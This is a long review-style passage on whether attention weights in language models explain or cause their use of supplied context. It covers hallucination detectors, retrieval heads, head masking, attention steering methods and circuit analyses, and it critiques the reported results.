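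LEMON also works on a network of tokens, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed it so that its output does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer or on the absolute numbering of the layers. A version without this constraint scored only 58.7. The result suggests that attention carries a modest signal of unsupported text that different models share.

Part of LEMON's score comes from the probability of each generated token, which it uses alongside attention. It scored 65.6 without the probabilities, and 64.5 with them but without the attention network. On these figures, attention adds about five points to what the same kind of detector scores using token probabilities alone.

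The researchers also tested LEMON, without retraining it, on two datasets in which models answer from parametric knowledge, without a supplied passage. Its average score across ten other models was 67.7, almost the same as on RAGTruth. If LEMON worked by detecting neglect of the supplied context, it should have been much less effective on these datasets, so it is probably detecting some more general sign of error in the attention weights.

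## What happens when attention is removed or increased

The detectors above rely on correlations. To find out whether attention affects the answer, researchers have to change it directly.

Early experiments gave some reason to doubt that it would. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the prediction.

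### Ways to intervene

Masking a head means setting its attention weights to zero, so it adds nothing to the running vector. If the model can then no longer answer from the passage, it needed that head. But masking stops a head from passing on any information, and general damage to the model can look like a failure to find the evidence. Researchers therefore also mask an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

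A narrower method blocks attention only from certain tokens to certain others, by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the three-token example, blocking "Taiwan" would raise "war" from 0.24 to 0.73 and "on" from 0.09 to 0.27. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method and acknowledges that the method ignores indirect effects. Later tokens may already have collected information from the blocked ones, and the model can still attend to those later tokens.

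*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions with the context first and the answer options last. Blocking attention from the options to the context, with no other change, reduced accuracy from 69.26% to 42.46%.

To raise attention, researchers add a bias b to the scores of chosen tokens, which multiplies their exponentials by eᵇ. If those tokens had attention mass m, their new mass is

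m′ = eᵇm / (eᵇm + 1 − m).

Setting b = log 100 raises a token's weight from 0.05 (the weight of "Taiwan" in the example with a sink) to 0.84. Raising tokens' weights in this way tests whether the model would have answered differently if it had attended more to them.

Researchers can also change the values. Token j contributes αⱼvⱼ to the head's output, so doubling vⱼ doubles that contribution without changing any attention weight. If answers improve, a change in attention weights cannot be the reason.

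### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy information from the context into the answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question about it. One needle was the statement that San Francisco's best activity is having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the weather is sunny.

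By their definition, a head copies a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same token that the model is writing at that moment. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and gₕ is the set that head h copies, then

retrieval score = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|.

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads exceeded this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of their base models.

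The score measures a correlation between where a head attends and what the model writes, so the researchers masked heads to test whether they affect the answer. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads had a much weaker effect. Without its top retrieval heads, a version of Llama-2-7B recommended going to the beach instead of recalling the sandwich and the park mentioned in the supplied text. With only some of those heads masked, it recalled the sandwich but not the park.

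Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking retrieval heads reduced its F1, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases they report, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On three other benchmarks, masking had little effect when the model answered immediately but substantially reduced performance when it reasoned step by step. They presume that the immediate answers came from parametric knowledge, and that step-by-step reasoning requires the model to repeatedly refer back to the question.

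These experiments are good evidence that models need a small set of heads to find information in a long context. They are weaker evidence about knowledge conflicts, because the researchers chose needles that the model could not already know. A head might be necessary for finding "Taiwan" in the passage without determining whether the model answers "Taiwan" or "Germany". Researchers have nevertheless built training methods on retrieval heads, including RHIO, from *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), and RetMask, from *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

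Experiments on newer models show the same pattern with better controls. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both text and images. They scored each head by the attention from the question to the evidence, minus the attention the evidence gets when "N/A" replaces the question. They then masked the top-scoring heads while the model answered two sets of questions about long documents.

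| Test | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.2% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| SlideVQA | 71.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |

Masking random heads lowered scores by 16 to 19 points, so some of the loss in the middle column is probably general damage. In needle tests, the retrieval heads mattered more than random heads from the same layers. When the researchers blocked only the paths from the evidence to the question and answer, and left the rest of each head intact, performance still dropped substantially. This is a stronger sign than the whole-head masking results that these heads carry the evidence itself.

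Masking the heads only while the model wrote the answer did much less damage than also masking them while it read the prompt, so much of the retrieval must happen during reading. A measure of attention taken only while the model writes, such as the lookback ratio, would miss that part.

### Different heads for different tokens

Because Wu and colleagues averaged over many tests, their method finds the heads that copy most often, which may not be the ones copying at a given moment. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (February 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues scored every head separately for each token that a model generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were copying at each step, and 238 copied at least once.

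Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with the 20 that scored highest on average. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, averaged 0.35. The similarity between the heads active at one step and those active at the next was only 0.28. With a fixed list of 100 heads, the similarity to the active heads fell to 0.12, and Lin and colleagues conclude that even broad fixed lists miss most of the active heads.

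Their own numbers are evidence against this. Jaccard similarity is low whenever one group is much larger than the other, so it would be only 0.13 even if all 13 active heads were always among the 100 on the list. The reported value of 0.1236 means that on average at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were on the list. For each of the other four models they tested, the same calculation gives at least 89% of the active heads. A model therefore seems to have a fairly stable pool of about 100 heads and use a different dozen or so at each step.

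Which heads are active at each step still matters. In a test where Llama 3.1 8B had to reproduce a random string of characters exactly, the researchers ran each step once to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This lowered accuracy far more than masking the same average number of top fixed heads or random heads. As they masked more of the active heads, up to 20 per step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though several heads from the fixed top 20 became active in their place. The comparison favors the active heads, since the researchers selected them for attending to the token the model was about to write.

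They also used five heads at a time to choose which parts of the context a model could see when answering questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Llama 3.1 8B gave an exactly matching answer 45.6% of the time with heads predicted for the current step, 39.8% with a fixed five and 27.2% with random heads. Predicted heads beat the fixed five by less than two percentage points in three other models, and did worse in Llama 3.2 3B, at 38.4% compared with 42.8%. A short fixed list is a reasonable approximation for many purposes, but a mask or training method that uses one will miss some of the heads that matter for a given word.

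### Raising attention on the evidence

Masking shows that models need some attention to the context, but not that more would help. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using a method called AutoPASTA. It builds on PASTA by automatically marking the text to emphasize, which a person does in the original method.

1. The model reads the question and passage and writes out the sentence that best supports an answer.
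2. A small separate model compares this sentence with every sentence in the passage and picks the closest match, in case the first model misquoted it. For questions that require several facts, the method finds a sentence for each.
3. The model gets the original prompt again and answers the question. In a chosen set of heads, the method subtracts log 100 from the scores of all tokens outside the key sentence, which has the same effect as adding log 100 to those inside it.

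The third step also reduces attention to sinks, so a steered head that would otherwise be inactive has to take most of its information from the key sentence. To choose the heads, the researchers steered one whole layer at a time on 1,000 practice questions, kept the best few layers, and then tested the heads in those layers individually.

They compared the method with ordinary prompting and with iterative prompting, which finds the same key sentence but only repeats it in the prompt. The scores below are averages of exact match and F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

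| Model | Ordinary prompt | Key sentence repeated | AutoPASTA | AutoPASTA, heads chosen on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 23.74 | 21.22 | 32.76 | 27.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.92 | 48.27 | 55.98 | 56.44 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 47.77 | 48.38 | 56.33 | 56.28 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 7.95% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is AutoPASTA's gain in percentage points over iterative prompting. Its gain over the ordinary prompt is 8.56 points. Repeating the key sentence hardly helped the two Llama models, so the improvement must come from steering attention rather than from finding the sentence.

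Steering attention toward the whole passage also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exact-match score on HotpotQA, from 42.6% with an ordinary prompt to 54.9%. Steering it toward only the key sentences raised the score to 58.1%, so about four-fifths of the gain required no knowledge of where the evidence was. This is unusually direct support for the idea that more attention to the supplied context improves answers.

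However, the experiment measured correct answers, not faithfulness under conflict, since the passages supported the true answers. Exact match also penalizes wordy answers. On Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B with an ordinary prompt scored 5.9% on exact match but 32.2 on F1, which suggests that many of its answers contained the right words among others. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter answers.

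Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, tested steering on conflicting facts. Each prompt has the form "Previously, [old fact]. Currently, [new fact]", followed by a question, and the score measures how well the model follows the new fact. Qwen3-4B scored 45.0 without help, 57.7 with asterisks around the new fact, and 97.2 with the steering method PASTA. It scored 99.0 with the researchers' own method, SEKA, which changes the key vectors of the highlighted tokens so that they receive more attention. These are large causal effects, but the researchers specified exactly which words both methods should emphasize, and those words contained the answer.

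The choice of heads matters too. SEKA steers only heads whose keys change when the question makes a passage relevant. A version that used random directions in the same heads still scored 95.0 on the conflicting facts. Without the restriction on heads, the random-direction version scored 86.1 on the conflicting facts and 42.0 on a task that required replacing pronouns in a biography, where the unsteered model scored 93.1.

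Increasing attention to the whole context did not always help either. In a test with 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, models did worst when that passage was in the middle. Using SEKA to steer them toward the middle passages improved their answers in those cases. Steering them toward all 30 helped mostly when the answer was near the beginning or end, and could make results slightly worse when it was in the middle. PASTA generally did worse than no steering. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the passage was short and mostly relevant, so emphasizing all of it was close to emphasizing the evidence.

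Finding the relevant tokens is harder when they change as the model writes. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links and had it trace a path through them. Its accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. Its retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but the total attention on that link fell sharply. DySCO uses the retrieval heads to select relevant tokens at each step, then raises attention to those tokens in every head. It improved scores on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms at 128,000 tokens. So a model can fail even when a few of its heads locate the evidence, because the other heads give that evidence too little weight.

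### Amplifying what heads pass on

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, intervene on the content that heads carry. They first compare hallucinated and factual tokens to find the layers where the two begin to diverge, mostly in the middle and later part of the model. In those layers, CoDA takes the context tokens that get the most attention and uses their value vectors as anchors. For each head, it measures how closely every token's value vector resembles the anchors, rescales the result to a number S from 0 to 1, and computes

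w = α + (2 − 2α) · σ(τ(S − 0.5)),

where α sets the minimum, τ sets how sharply w changes, and σ is the same function as in Lookback Lens. It then multiplies the token's attention weight by w. A token with S = 0.5 gets w = 1 and stays the same, tokens that resemble the anchors more count for more, and the others count for less. If α were 0.5, w would range from about 0.5 to 1.5.

The formula changes the attention weights, but the researchers describe it as amplifying values aligned with the evidence. Both descriptions are correct because (w · a)v = a(w · v). The formula does not rescale the weights to sum to 1 afterwards, so amplifying one token's weight leaves the others unchanged.

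Shi, Xie and colleagues measured context recall, the share of facts in an answer that the context supports, on six question-answering datasets. CoDA beat the unmodified model on all six by an average of 8.6 points, with gains ranging from 1.3 points on TriviaQA to 14.2 on SearchQA. The paper describes CoDA as the best method on every dataset, but its results show one competitor slightly ahead on Natural Questions and another on TriviaQA. GPT-4o also preferred CoDA's answers to ReDeEP's in 56% to 61% of comparisons on RAGTruth. Some of these preferences may be superficial, since in three of the five examples the paper discusses, the two answers contained the same facts and differed in wording.

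CoDA uses the content of the value vectors to decide which tokens to amplify, and its success fits the earlier point that attention weights alone do not determine what a head passes on. But the researchers did not test a version that raised the same tokens' weights without using their values, so the experiment does not show how much the value vectors add. The method also relies on attention to choose its anchors, so it would probably amplify the wrong content if the model attended to the wrong part of the passage.

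### More attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya reached a more negative conclusion. They examined five base models (models not trained to follow instructions): distilgpt2, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. The largest has 3.2 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 512 tokens long.

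They first measured the fall in average attention with distance, which they call attention degradation. Compared with a token five positions back, a token 50 positions back got 79% less attention in OPT, 85% less in Llama 1B and 90% less in GPT-2. They then tested whether function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation, help to pass information in steps between distant parts of a sentence.

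Some results supported the idea. In OPT, replacing prepositions usually hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words, but the other models showed no such consistent pattern. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas reduced the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the random words reduced it by 0.029.

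If function words carry information because models attend to them, more attention to them should help. The researchers added a bias of up to 2.0 to the attention scores of all function words, in every head and layer. At the highest setting, average attention to a function word five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT, a relative increase of 16%, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 1B, a relative increase of 24%. These increases are surprisingly small, because a bias of 2 multiplies a token's exponentiated attention score by 7.4, which would raise function words' share of attention in a head from 10% to 45%.

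When a study tries to steer a model's attention, it is good practice to check that the attention has moved. In *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026), the model gave relevant concepts 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones whether the steering mechanism was on or off, so the ratio was not evidence that the mechanism worked. Switching the mechanism off also changed no answers. Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved, but only at a distance of five tokens, and most of the distances they tested were longer.

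The predicted improvement mostly failed to appear.

| Model | Effect of more attention to function words |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant change; best result +0.33 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No significant change |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 points worse at long ones, about zero overall |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 5.03 points worse, in only two runs |

The outcome measure is unclear. The table's figures are percentage points of "degradation", and the paper's only formula for degradation applies to attention weights. If the researchers used that formula here, the experiment measured how attention changed with distance, not whether predictions improved.

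Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but does not cause it. They suggest that function words matter because of the information in their running vectors. Adding a comma adds another such vector, whereas increasing attention to an existing comma does not change the information in its vector.

Their last experiment supports this less than they believe. A model read four facts about invented names, separated by filler text, and had to rank the correct name above the other three. With 80 tokens between the fact and the question, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama 1B in 58.5%. Attention falls more steeply in Llama 1B, so its lower score is what attention degradation would predict, although the paper presents the result as the opposite. The better evidence for their view is that both models improved as the distance grew and attention fell, but the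 spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is the choice of tokens. AutoPASTA, SEKA and DySCO raise attention to text that contains the answer or leads to it, while Dangal and Shakya raised attention to words such as "the" and "of". A model could rely heavily on evidence tokens and still gain nothing from more attention to function words. Steering every head is probably not the problem in itself, since DySCO does that too.

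| Method | Tokens emphasized | Heads steered | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPASTA | Key sentences | A selected set | Vicuna-7B; Llama 3, 8B and 70B |
| SEKA | Text marked in advance | A selected set | Qwen3, 4B to 14B; Gemma 3, 4B and 12B |
| DySCO | Tokens found by retrieval heads | All | Qwen3, 4B to 32B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| Dangal and Shakya | Function words | All | Base models up to 3.2B |

The strength of the intervention may also matter. AutoPASTA divides the exponentials of all other tokens by 100, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it worked about equally well with any factor from 50 to 3,000. Dangal and Shakya's largest factor was 7.4, and the shift they measured was even smaller.

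The steering experiment used encyclopedia text, where the next word often depends on grammar and the last few words, so extra attention had less opportunity to help. The positive results come mostly from questions whose answers are in the prompt, and AutoPASTA uses heads chosen specifically to improve scores on such questions. Model size could also matter, because GPT-2 scored below chance on the four-fact test, and a model that cannot use a fact has little to gain from attending to it.

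The negative result therefore counts against the idea that any increase in attention to the context helps, but not against the narrower claim that more attention to the evidence helps. None of these studies compared the two directly by applying the same bias to evidence tokens and to function words, in the same model and on questions with altered passages.

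## Why attending to evidence is not the same as using it

The steering experiments suggest that models often answer better when they attend more to the right sentence. But an answer does not necessarily depend on the sentence the model attended to most. A model can attend heavily to the evidence and still give the answer it would have given without it.

### From attention weight to influence

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its value vector is small. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, "the" and "Taiwan", and each value vector has only two entries.

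| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.8 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 |
| "Taiwan" | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

"The" has four times the weight of "Taiwan", but "Taiwan" adds 2.5 times as much to the running vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring attention by the length in the last column, ‖αⱼvⱼ‖, instead of the weight alone. Attention sinks largely disappear under this measure, since the first token in the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues examined had a large weight but the smallest value vector.

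Length is still an incomplete measure because direction matters too. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that word. Suppose the vector for "Taiwan" minus the vector for "Germany" is (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore everything that happens in between, the token "Taiwan" contributes 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 to the choice between the two answers, while "the" contributes 0.38 despite its shorter vector.

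Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, take direction into account with gradients, which measure how fast the score of the next word changes as each entry of the attention output changes. If wc is the gradient for entry c, their score for token i in one layer is

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ wc αᵢ vᵢc), summed over all entries c,

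where αᵢ is a less sharply peaked version of the attention weight. They tested it on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, by deleting tokens with high scores and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Averaged over five datasets, deleting tokens by raw attention in the last layer changed predictions about as much as deleting them by random scores (0.768 and 0.779 for one model, 0.507 and 0.499 for the other). Their own method scored 0.919 and 0.520.

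Those averages make raw attention look worse than it was. For the first model, one dataset of yes-or-no questions has scores several times larger than the rest, and without it the averages are 0.57 for raw attention, 0.50 for random scores and 0.55 for the new method. When the researchers kept the high-scoring tokens instead of deleting them, raw attention beat random scores for both models and was slightly ahead of the new method. Ogasa and Arase also found that multiplying weights by the size of the value vectors hardly changed their detector's scores. Although the correction is sound in theory, it did not make attention a much better guide in these tests.

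One reason may be that earlier layers mix information between tokens. The vector at the end of the question may already contain "Taiwan", so a head that attends to the question mark could be using information from the passage. Value vectors do not resolve this, because they show how much a position contributed but not which word the information originally came from.

Later layers can also override the information that an attention head adds. Suppose the attention heads leave "Taiwan" two points ahead of "Germany" in the scores that the model turns into probabilities. If these are the only two candidates, "Taiwan" has a probability of 0.88. If a feed-forward layer then adds three points to "Germany", the probability of "Taiwan" falls to 0.27. The attention weights in the earlier heads are the same in both cases.

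### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the model's output when the word was left out. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that they found no consistent correlation with either. Jain and Wallace also tested alternative attention weights, which they produced by shuffling the originals and by searching for weights that were as different as possible but left the output nearly unchanged.

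Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. In a real model, the same parameters produce the weights for every input, so the weights cannot be set separately for each sentence. Finding other weights that give nearly the same prediction for one sentence does not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

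They proposed four tests of when attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they trained a model to attend differently from the original while making similar predictions. They found alternative weights that did this, which Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, take as a sign that attention does not always explain a prediction accurately. But the alternatives did not perform as reliably as the weights the original model had learned, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022).

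The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation has to do. If it must be the only possible account of a prediction, the existence of alternative weights is a serious problem. Alternative weights don't matter if an explanation only has to identify which words the model relied on this time, and the natural test is then to remove those words and see whether the answer changes. Serrano and Smith's experiments were closer to this test, because they set attention weights to zero and measured the effect. The weights helped predict that effect, but gradients predicted it better.

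Bastings and Filippova point out that most of the debate concerned simple text classifiers, which output a label such as "positive" for a film review. These were recurrent networks that read the text in both directions and then applied a single attention mechanism. Each word's vector already reflected its neighbors before attention was applied, so even these models had the mixing problem. Current language models have many layers, so information can bypass any one attention weight in more ways, but researchers can also examine many more heads, some of which may be much more informative than others.

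### A learned weight for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They count a part of the context as influential if removing it makes the model's answer less probable, which is the same idea as using evidence. Their method, AT2, learns to predict that effect from attention weights.

1. The model answers a question from a context, which the researchers divide into parts, such as single tokens or sentences.
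2. They hide each part with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in every head and layer, and record the new probability of the same answer. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples.
3. For each head h, they add up the attention that the answer gives to part s, averaged over the answer's tokens. Call this Aₕ(s).
4. They learn one coefficient θₕ per head, so that the score Σ θₕAₕ(s), added up over the parts left visible, tracks the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

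Like AT2, Lookback Lens learned one coefficient per attention head, but it was trained on labels for whether the text was supported. AT2 was trained on the effects of removing parts of the context, so its scores are predictions about cause and effect.

They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of summaries and questions. It predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that hides parts of the context at least 32 times for every new answer. It also consistently beat a plain average over all heads, which did especially badly with Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model had to find the shortest field goal by the American football kicker Neil Rackers. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the passage (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The plain average gave its highest score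 to a seemingly arbitrary token.

So attention weights do contain information about what a model uses, and averaging all the heads hides much of it. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, whereas Lookback Lens often failed on new tasks. The difference may be because finding the sentence a model used for an answer is easier than judging whether that sentence supports the answer.

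However, AT2 compares parts of the context only with one another. Its training objective is the correlation between predicted and actual effects within each example, which would be the same if every effect were ten times smaller. In the Taiwan example, AT2 might correctly rank the sentence about the declaration of war first, even if removing that sentence hardly changed the probability of "Germany". AT2 can therefore show which part of a passage mattered most, but not whether the passage mattered much compared with parametric knowledge.

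### Attention compared with information gain

In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether attention could identify the passage that supports an answer. They took questions and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and had Gemini 3 Flash write two false versions of each passage that kept the topic and style but changed the facts needed for the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct then processed each of the three passages with the question and the correct answer, and the researchers ranked the passages by several scores.

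Two scores used attention in the final layer, averaged over heads. One was the total attention from the answer to the passage, and the other was the highest weight on any single passage token, averaged over the answer's tokens. A third score, information gain, measures how much the passage raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = [log P(answer | question, passage) − log P(answer | question)] / number of answer tokens.

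They also measured how similar the passage was to the question and answer, using separate models that turn text into vectors. The results are mean reciprocal ranks. A question scores 1 if the true passage came first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, so random ordering would average 0.611.

| Score | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Total attention to the passage | 0.588 |
| Similarity of text vectors | 0.714 to 0.727 |
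| Highest attention on one token | 0.792 |
| Information gain | 0.977 |

Total attention did slightly worse than chance. This is not very surprising, because the three passages had the same topic and structure, and a model has to read a false passage as much as a true one. The highest single weight did better, probably because the true passage contains the answer and some heads attend to a word when the model is about to repeat it. Its score means that it ranked the true passage first for between 58% and 69% of questions, compared with at least 95% for information gain.

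The test favored information gain in one respect, because Han and colleagues kept only questions that the same small model got wrong without a passage and right with the true one. The true passage was therefore almost certain to raise the probability of the correct answer. They also averaged attention over all heads in a single layer, which is close to the method that worked badly in the AT2 experiments. The result is strong evidence against using total attention to judge whether a passage supports an answer, but weaker evidence against using attention in well-chosen heads.

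### Circuits for context and memory

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of a model that produce an answer from a supplied passage and the parts that produce one from memory. They call each set of parts a circuit. They studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 using 1,000 factual questions, each paired with a passage written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

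To make the models answer from the passage, the researchers replaced the correct answer in it with a similar one. For example, one passage placed Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica, in Africa. To make the models answer from memory, the researchers replaced the answer with text that could not be an answer, so the same passage read "Located in —".

They found the circuits by a method called path patching.

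1. They ran the model on the question and altered passage and recorded its answer.
2. They ran it again with unrelated words in place of the subject and the answer, which made the original answer improbable.
3. They copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the second run into the first, and kept every other component as it was in the first run. Only that component's direct effect on the final prediction could then change.
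4. They scored the component as 1 minus the probability of the original answer, averaged over all questions, so that a score near 1 means the answer depended on it.
5. They added the highest-scoring components one by one until the group as a whole scored high enough.

For answers from the passage, about ten attention heads were enough for a score above 0.95. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads to reach a relatively high score, and feed-forward layers were consistently more important for them. Llama-3-8B was a partial exception, because its last feed-forward layer alone scored 0.9 for answers from the passage. Basu and colleagues then disabled the context circuit on three ordinary question-answering datasets, including NQ-Swap. This reduced accuracy more than disabling a random circuit, so the context circuit matters beyond the questions they used to find it.

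They describe the overlap between the two circuits as low, but of the 14 context heads they list for each model, three in Vicuna, four in Phi-3 and six in Llama-3 are also in the memory circuit. The two kinds of answer seem to rely on different but overlapping sets of components.

A few heads in the context circuit attended very precisely to the answer in the passage. In Vicuna, the clearest was head 30 in layer 18. It still attended to the same place when the model answered from memory, which makes it a particularly clear case of attention without use. With the Vinson Massif passage, for example, the head would attend to the dash after "Located in" while the model answers "Antarctica".

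The researchers then tried to make the model answer from the passage instead of from memory. In one experiment, they multiplied the highest attention score among the context tokens by ten before the softmax, in each head of the three most important attention layers. The model then gave the passage's answer on 92% of the memory questions. In another, they removed the direct effect of the most important feed-forward layers in the memory circuit, and the model gave the passage's answer on 68%. The main text describes replacing those layers' outputs with their average, while the appendix describes setting them to zero.

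The 92% figure is consistent with the finding that the model was already attending to the right place, because the intervention affected every head in three layers, 96 in total. Attention to the answer in one head was evidently not enough to determine the output, but very strong attention in all 96 was. The change was also extreme. In the earlier three-token example, multiplying the score of "Taiwan" by ten would raise that score from 2 to 20 and the token's weight from 0.67 to more than 0.9999. The experiment is evidence that attention can cause a model to use the passage, and that high attention in one head does not show that the model has used it.

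Using a dash as the passage's answer limits what the result can show about knowledge conflicts. A passage that reads "Located in —" lacks an answer, like the FaithEval items where the model should reply "unknown", so it does not contradict the model's answer that the mountain is in Antarctica. In the paper's memory examples, switching to the passage's answer means writing a punctuation mark. Basu and colleagues showed that strong enough attention can force a model to copy an implausible token, but they did not test whether the same method would make a model answer "Africa" when it would otherwise answer "Antarctica".

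They also tried a gentler use of the pointing head, adding the sentence it picked out to the prompt as a hint. This improved answers by up to 9% on datasets that included NQ-Swap. The head had found useful information even when the model had not used it the first time.

### Finding the evidence and losing it

In longer answers, models also write unsupported statements after attending to relevant text. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on RAGTruth, where the supplied documents are accurate. It measured the model's use of context separately from its use of parametric knowledge.

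The external context score starts from the 10% of context tokens to which a head attends most. It averages those tokens' vectors in the model's last layer and compares the average, e, with the last-layer vector x of the token that the model is writing:

external context score = e·x / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attention weights only select which tokens to compare, and the score depends on whether the new token resembles those tokens.

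The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's next-word probabilities. The researchers convert the running vector into these probabilities just before and just after the layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical.

Average external context scores were higher in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Parametric knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues built a detector that added up the parametric knowledge scores and subtracted the external context scores. The better of its two versions reached an AUROC of 74.6 for Llama-2-7B, 82.4 for Llama-2-13B and 75.2 for Llama-3-8B, 1.6 to 4.3 points above the best competing detector.

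Nearly every head showed the same difference, which probably means that the score measures something other than the work of individual heads. Every head's score uses the same vector x for the token being written. Supported text also tends to resemble its source, so almost any selection of context tokens might be more similar to supported text than to unsupported text. The parametric score has a similar problem. A feed-forward layer can change the prediction by processing what the heads brought in from the passage, and the score would count this change as parametric knowledge.

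The researchers therefore also intervened by replacing the attention scores with random noise in 32 copying heads, which are heads whose value and output matrices tend to reproduce the token they attend to. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses much more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did. This shows that those components matter for truthful responses, although a tenfold increase in a layer's output could disrupt a model for many reasons besides too much parametric knowledge.

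In the experiment most relevant here, a smaller one, Sun and colleagues took responses that contained hallucinations, split the source document into short passages, and found the passage the model attended to most while writing the unsupported text. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this passage could reveal the conflict between the document and the response. The researchers conclude that the model usually attends to the right information and then loses it, perhaps because other heads suppress what the copying heads bring in.

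The figure would be more informative with a comparison. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o would have given the same answer about a randomly chosen passage from the document, or about the most-attended passage in truthful responses. If the documents were short and repetitive, it might have given that answer about many passages. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most of these errors came from attending to an entirely irrelevant part of the document.

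*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models find the relevant text even when they answer wrongly. It measures the average attention per token that each sentence received just as the model began its answer. In the deeper layers of several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, sentences containing the evidence received much more attention than the others, whether the answer was right or wrong.

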